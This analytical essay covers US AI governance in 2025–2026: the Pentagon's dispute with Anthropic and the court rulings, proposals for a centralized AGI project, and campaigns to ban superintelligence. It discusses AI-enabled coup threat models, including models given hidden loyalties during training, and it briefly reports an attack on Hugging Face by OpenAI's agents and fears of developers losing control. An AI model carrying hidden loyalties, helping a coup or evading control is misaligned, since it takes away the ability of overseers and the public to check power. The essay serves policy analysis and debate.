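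A national project would need much preparation to secure its model weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead forecaster of *AI 2027*, told the interviewer Rodriguez that security staff at major developers assume China has probably penetrated their companies already. Moving the work into a government building would not solve this. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a project built from today's parts could put Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices in its own data centers, and that moving the supply chains home would take years. The Action Plan's proposed standards are a start, but a government that expected to run such a project by 2028 would already have had to start replacing parts.

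In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the predictions in *Situational Awareness* against events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technical predictions had come true or were on course. Most of the political ones had not. There had been no merger, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, no coalition had formed, and export controls had loosened. Dubach considers these findings provisional because some of the predictions have deadlines in 2028 or later.

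Aschenbrenner foresaw what would alarm Washington. He expected a frightening demonstration around 2026, such as AI that could hack critical systems by itself. Models with that ability appeared in the spring of 2026, and the White House responded with a voluntary testing scheme. He thought such a shock would lead officials to ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The evidence so far suggests that an administration can take the danger seriously and still prefer to leave development to companies. He could fairly reply that two more years may change this, since he compared the government's response to its late reaction to Covid.

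### What the strategists made of the administration

Before the election, Aschenbrenner wrote that the country would need the government for this task "regardless of the Administration". Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, published six weeks after the president's dominance order, warns that an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" would bring sabotage. However, the administration's agenda is less provocative than its language, because rivals have little reason to attack a country that sells them chips and has no single project to sabotage. The administration's push for domestic chip factories and military adoption also fits the paper's advice on competitiveness.

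Amodei changed his position the most. His 2024 strategy had relied on democracies to use their military advantage well, but by 2026 he was asking who would restrain them. In January 2026 he published a sequel to "Machines of Loving Grace", in which he doubted whether political systems were mature enough to wield the power that AI would give them. He wanted "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies", with firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. His coalition also needed to deny chips to China, and that month he compared selling them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

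Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei's coalition strategy was against America's own security interests. He objected that nobody knows how to control the systems the coalition would race to build, so it would gain nothing by building them first. *Current Affairs*, a left-wing magazine, objected that the plan would give more power to an American military under President Trump.

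### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government's dispute with Anthropic, which began in late 2025, is the clearest evidence so far of how this administration behaves when a developer insists on limits. Anthropic had been a willing supplier. Intelligence and defense agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. Its terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. The relevant prohibitions were on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

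The facts come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

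On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its models without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

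Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency issued Anthropic stop-work orders, less than three months after the department had signed the company up for the Genesis Mission. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum had called the company hostile, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

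#### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon used two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the defense code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it | The same kinds of act, and also "manipulate" it |
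| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2 to 1 |
| Next step | Further appeals likely | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had punished the company without first giving it a hearing. She also found that Hegseth had no legal power to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business. The government first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Government lawyers conceded that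 Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's only remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, but Lin noted that officials were at the same time discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model in sensitive work.

The D.C. Circuit considered the broader 2018 law, and the majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Even if the company cannot alter a deployed model, it decides through training how the next version will behave, and the Pentagon cannot use the same version forever. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, agreeing that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected but finding that the Pentagon had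 excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" alongside the other verbs in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deception and subversion. A contractor that openly enforces a term it has negotiated engages in neither. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, an association of technology companies, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

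Henderson's reading seems better to me on the consequences, if not necessarily on the text.

The majority's point about training applies to every developer, since all developers shape how their next models behave. If doing so is enough to make a company a security risk, the label depends on whether the secretary objects to the company's terms.

The case was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the 2018 designation remains in force, and Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's systems.

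#### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon had a serious argument that an elected government, not a company, should decide how the armed forces fight, and that commanders need to know software will work when needed. Michael's memorandum cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record connect the questioning to the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use.

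Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful uses (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026). Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the Maryland radio station WFMD reported.

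These are good reasons to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. They do not explain why it tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that sells to the military. If the Pentagon did not want the two prohibited uses, it would have given up little beyond the principle by accepting the restrictions.

Anthropic could refuse because it had other customers, its own money and access to the courts. Researchers inside a national project would have none of these, so any limit on how the state used its superintelligence would have to come from law or from the officials themselves. Competition among suppliers did not preserve Anthropic's limits. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included safeguards. Amodei dismissed them as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

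### One project and the concentration of power

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, tentatively concluded that centralizing Western AGI development would probably be a mistake. Hadshar and Davidson thought the effect on racing was unclear, since a merger would end competition among Western companies but might push China to speed up. They were also uncertain about the effect on security, because one project is easier to guard but a more attractive target. They found the effect on power clearer, because a single project would have no domestic competitor. Its leaders could gain enormous influence over the rest of society, and the United States could gain the same over other countries.

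Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden described the worst case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). A coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can stop it if enough of them refuse. AI systems that can do their work remove that check. The paper identifies three ways a coup could happen: officials openly build military AI that is loyal to one leader, somebody hides such a loyalty in a model during training, or a small group keeps the strongest systems to itself. It recommends training models to refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest capabilities.

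Aschenbrenner had replies to much of this. He argued that without a government project, the cost of training would leave two or three companies in the lead rather than many small developers, and each company would be run by an unelected chief executive. He added that governments already hold weapons that could kill most of their citizens, and that societies restrain them through constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders, not by letting companies keep nuclear arsenals. He wanted Congress involved and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's leaders, unlike in the Manhattan Project, which even the vice president did not know about. He expected allies in the coalition to provide a further check.

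His argument has a gap. In one of his own footnotes, he warns that a chief executive could overthrow the government without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. A president could likewise act without soldiers' help if AI had replaced them, and officers who refuse illegal orders would then no longer be a safeguard.

Others accept that a government might centralize AGI development anyway and try to make the result safer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out four priorities and seven features for a project under direct federal control. Such designs are worth having ready, but the features would have to bind the officials in charge, and the dispute with Anthropic shows how those officials may treat a limit they dislike.

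Forethought's main safeguard, a model that refuses to help with a coup, could in principle be compatible with the Pentagon's phrase "all lawful uses", because a coup is illegal. The difficulty is who decides what is lawful while events are under way. If the commander decides, the refusal offers no protection. If the developer builds the answer into the model, it is doing what the D.C. Circuit majority treated as a supply chain risk. Congress could settle this by writing the limits into law and requiring them in every military model, whichever company or agency built it.

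## What advocates of a halt did after January 2025

Advocates of a halt had less to lose from the dominance agenda than it seems, because the Biden administration had never supported them. They look like the biggest losers because a halt requires more of a government than either of the other two families of transition plans.

### Two administrations that would not stop

The best-known call for a halt dates from March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, then about a week old, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 1,000 scientists and executives signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) says the pause would have applied to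 only a very small number of projects, leaving other research and products already on sale unaffected.

None of the leading companies agreed to pause training, and the White House imposed no moratorium. The government could not stop a training run under either the voluntary commitments of that July or the reporting order of October. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the reporting duty began at roughly five times the size at which the signatories had wanted training to stop. In January 2025 President Biden signed an order to speed up construction of AI data centers.

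Neither administration supported a halt, but the change of president still set these groups back. Enforcing a halt would have required the reports that lapsed with the Biden order. The groups also lost officials who had named evasion of human control as a danger.

### What the plans need from a president

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, while Biden was still in office. The plan called for countries to pass laws that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. They would then set up international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing those laws, and use the time to develop a science of AI that people can control.

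ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists laws that a country could pass immediately. They would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, along with abilities that might lead to it, such as automated AI research and hacking. Before running a system, a company would have to show that the system would not use a forbidden ability, and developers of advanced AI would need licenses. In the United States, these laws would require an act of Congress and enforcement through five presidential terms. *A Narrow Path* also assumes regulators independent of political decisions. ControlAI's brief for other countries proposes turning national AI safety institutes into such regulators. The American institute has no licensing power and now reports informally to the White House.

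Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute published *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) six weeks after President Trump's dominance order. The essay proposes preventing the development of artificial general intelligence as well as superintelligence, and building narrower tools instead. Its plan limits the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a model, and chips would enforce part of the limit. In one design, a chip performs only a licensed amount of computation before its owner needs new permission, so an authority could switch off a model by withholding the next license. Other chips could cap the speed at which a model runs, or produce cryptographic proof of how somebody trained it. The US government would have to require American chip designers to include these features, and Nvidia has lobbied hard against much milder rules.

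The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, spent years studying how to control superintelligence and now argues that nobody should build it yet. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four futures: an American national project, light regulation like today's, a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's AI, and an "off switch" followed by a halt. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe is unacceptable in all but the last.

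In November 2025 MIRI researchers drafted an agreement for such a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap training runs, track AI chips to check compliance, and outlaw research that advances toward superintelligence. The cap is 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the usual American threshold and about a twentieth of what GPT-4's training used. A related MIRI draft for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties.

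None of the three plans can produce a global halt if the White House opposes it, but each allows for an unwilling president in a different way. ControlAI bypasses the president, on the theory that countries can build pressure for a treaty by legislating at home. Aguirre appeals to self-interest, arguing that a state would gain no power by building an AI system it cannot control. MIRI's strategy paper, written for national security officials, proposes building the means for a halt now so that a later government could use them. MIRI's approach is the most workable under a hostile president, since parts of the dominance agenda, such as chips that report their location, would help it, but it would not slow AI development by itself.

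Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, conceded in June 2026 that there was "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation". In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) answers that people were just as pessimistic about nuclear non-proliferation, and argues that an agreement would be enforceable because the chip supply chain is so narrow. Nvidia designs most of the best chips, TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. TSMC and ASML are outside the United States, so in principle Taiwan and the Netherlands could cut off supply without Washington. It is hard to imagine either doing so against an American president's wishes, since both rely on American protection.

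### One legislator at a time

After January 2025, ControlAI's staff wrote to legislators, asked for a meeting, explained the risk of extinction from AI and asked for public support. The group piloted this approach in Britain, where more than 20 members of the country's parliaments signed up within three months, over a third of those it had briefed.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | More than 100 British legislators support the campaign |
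| March 2026 | 279 legislators briefed in several countries, and more than 90 US congressional offices |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 British legislators signed up: 93 in Westminster, 32 in the devolved legislatures |
| June 2026 | More than 150 supporters in Britain and Canada together |
| September 2026 | More than 70 MPs and peers ask the prime minister to back a ban |

According to ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, the campaign began by raising awareness and moved to arguing for a prohibition as legislators came to understand the issue. Its supporters included Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes her as leading the effort in London. ControlAI (2026) reported that the campaign also helped bring about hearings in the Canadian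 parliament.

An outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, compared the group's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask. It concluded that more money for this work would probably be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. But it counted only sign-ups, and a legislator gives up very little by signing. About half of the 93 supporters in Westminster sat in the House of Commons, where they made up roughly 7% of the 650 members.

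In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed to ban superintelligence by law. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach. The lawmakers' support is a better sign for the campaign than the sign-ups were, because so many of them backed an explicit ban and not just a statement of concern. A British ban would apply to Google DeepMind's researchers in London, though Google could move the work.

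Progress in Washington was slower. ControlAI began there in mid-2025 with about one staff member, who within five months had briefed 18 of the 535 members of Congress in person. By its own count, it has now briefed more than 100 members and congressional staff.

### A book, a statement and new allies

Other advocates took the argument to the public. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that any superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, whichever country built it. The treaty drafts follow from this claim. Shortly before the book came out, a MIRI researcher argued in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that a danger to people everywhere requires a global agreement.

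On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute's 2023 letter had called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, a limit that companies soon passed. The new statement set no end date and did not cover existing models.

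It also drew signatures from people who agree on little else. Signers included Steve Bannon, President Trump's former adviser; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. *Cheat sheet*, a guide for volunteers who lobby legislators, puts the total at more than 136,000 signatures. The Republican names mattered most for strategy because the administration could dismiss Biden's former officials more easily than the president's own supporters.

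Religious leaders gave advocates of a halt another way to reach the political right. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical leaders who had advised Trump, wrote to him supporting useful AI tools and opposing autonomous machines smarter than people. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, signed the October statement.

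Protests stayed small. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco to ask the company to stop its frontier work, but it did not. Michael Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind in London with a more modest request, that the company agree to stop releasing frontier models if its rivals did the same. In January 2026 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused. There is no evidence that the protest influenced him. A month later Dario Amodei also said he favored trying to slow down if other countries did, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders.

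### Data centers as a lever

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill that joined concern about superintelligence with local opposition to data centers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) describes the bill as the first of its kind. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) would bar construction of new AI data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI.

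*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) lists what that law would have to contain. New data centers could not raise household electricity bills, harm the environment or receive federal subsidies. Local people would have to approve them, and union members would have to build them. The union condition is the clearest appeal to labor in any of these proposals, and it could benefit the construction trades, which might otherwise oppose a moratorium.

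The bill is a blunt way to stop superintelligence. It would leave existing clusters running, and developers could keep training stronger models on them. Companies would have a strong reason to build abroad, so the sponsors added limits on exporting advanced chips to countries without AI safety laws. The condition about electricity bills also shows that the alliance is weak, because a developer that paid for its own power plants could satisfy many of the people who now object.

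Still, opposition to data centers attracts supporters whom arguments about extinction do not. Sanders and Bannon both oppose data centers (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). In September 2026, both attended the same AI conference in Washington.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill aimed at the technology itself. They released it on 23 September. Sanders cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July.

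*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would pause the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from models and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

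The bill's most disputed passage defines "superintelligence precursor characteristics" as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get around restrictions in order to hack, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people, and to modify one's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research, so by their own description it would outlaw the leading models now in use. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

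The objection is right about the text, and the main definition makes the problem worse. In the institute's July tests, four models each answered about nine in ten graduate-level science questions correctly, so a prosecutor could argue that current systems already match human performance across many domains. If they do, they fall under the permanent ban, which leaves little for the temporary pause to cover. The word "possess" might even cover someone who had downloaded a capable open-weight model such as GLM-5.2.

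Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Supporters of a halt can add that the bill is meant to cover today's strongest models, since those models help build the next ones. That position is coherent, but restricting current models is different from banning a future technology, and the bill's title refers only to the ban.

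Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave the bill "long odds" in a Congress that had struggled to pass much weaker rules. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which worries about the same dangers, praised the sponsors for their seriousness and asked for "a more measured approach". Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will have to start again in the new Congress. If it passes, President Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

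Casar has begun to narrow the demand. On 6 November, the day after the testing organization METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, he posted "Ban RSI". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He later told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on this alone might win Republican votes. The bill would also overlap with the speed limit that Amodei proposed three weeks later. That limit, a waiting period, is much less than a ban, but legislators could bargain over its length.

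### Whether the change of strategy worked

Polls seem to favor the campaigners. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, chose the questions for a survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. In that survey, 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever, and 5% preferred fast development without regulation. The volunteers' guide also cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 97% of Americans agreed that AI needs rules, but people who want rules may not want a halt.

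Timing is a bigger problem for the claim that the new strategy won public support. In April 2023, within two weeks of the original letter, YouGov asked more than 20,000 American adults about a six-month pause, and 69% supported it. The questions differ, so the two figures don't show a decline. But they suggest that most Americans already favored slowing down before ControlAI briefed any legislators or MIRI published its book. The campaigners have had to make people care enough to act on an opinion they already held.

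The votes and the 2026 campaign show little progress toward a halt. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament has passed one. In the midterm elections, the two large political networks funded by AI money fought over how strict regulation should be. Democrats who may run for president in 2028 rushed out AI proposals in September, but the examples in the Associated Press report, from the governors of Maryland and California, concern oversight rather than a halt. The data-center issue may have done more to help advocates of a halt. The same report cites a poll in which Americans had grown more worried over the past year about AI's effect on the environment.

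Events did more than persuasion to change policy in Washington. The June testing order followed the arrival of models that could hack at scale, and *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) traces the proposals from both parties to fears that developers were losing control of their models. The campaign contributed by having bills, treaty drafts and sympathetic legislators ready when the incidents came. Its supporters went from a letter in 2023 to bills in two countries by late 2026. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had also both delayed training for a time, though neither company supports a halt.

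### The lead that a halt might give away

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, opposed the Sanders-Casar bill on the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause, even of several years, might be necessary, but considers a permanent ban by one country "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He adds that authoritarian governments could game rules that depend on hard-to-measure abilities.

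The institute's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that if American companies stopped and Chinese companies kept their pace, they would close the overall American lead in about half a year. Tighter chip controls would lengthen that time, and selling H200s to China shortens it.

Advocates of a halt reply that the lead is worth less than it looks. The MIRI researcher argued in the 2025 talk that racing ahead of China leaves only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems, which is too little time. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first will also be the first to lose control of it. Advocates also deny wanting the United States to stop alone for long. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) allows for a domestic pause only if Washington is confident that other countries' technology is not yet a threat, and would use that pause as leverage for a global one. The Sanders-Casar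 bill likewise directs the government to seek agreements abroad and use export controls.

Much of the disagreement is about whether China's leaders would stop if the United States offered to. They might stop because they also fear losing control, or they might agree to stop and then cheat. Miotti (2026) thinks satellites and the narrow supply chain would expose cheating today, but expects better algorithms and smaller chips to make monitoring much harder, perhaps within a few years. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti therefore urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

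The critics have the stronger argument on this bill. A pause gives a negotiator leverage if the other side believes the pause could end. Only another act of Congress could end the bill's ban on superintelligence, and its pause on other advanced AI would end when the new department finished its rules, whatever China had done by then. Marcus prefers Aguirre's wording, which would let developers build more capable systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. That would give companies a reason to do the safety research, but it does not address China either. Congress could address China by letting the president lift the pause if Beijing refused inspections, though that would leave the decision to whoever was president at the time.
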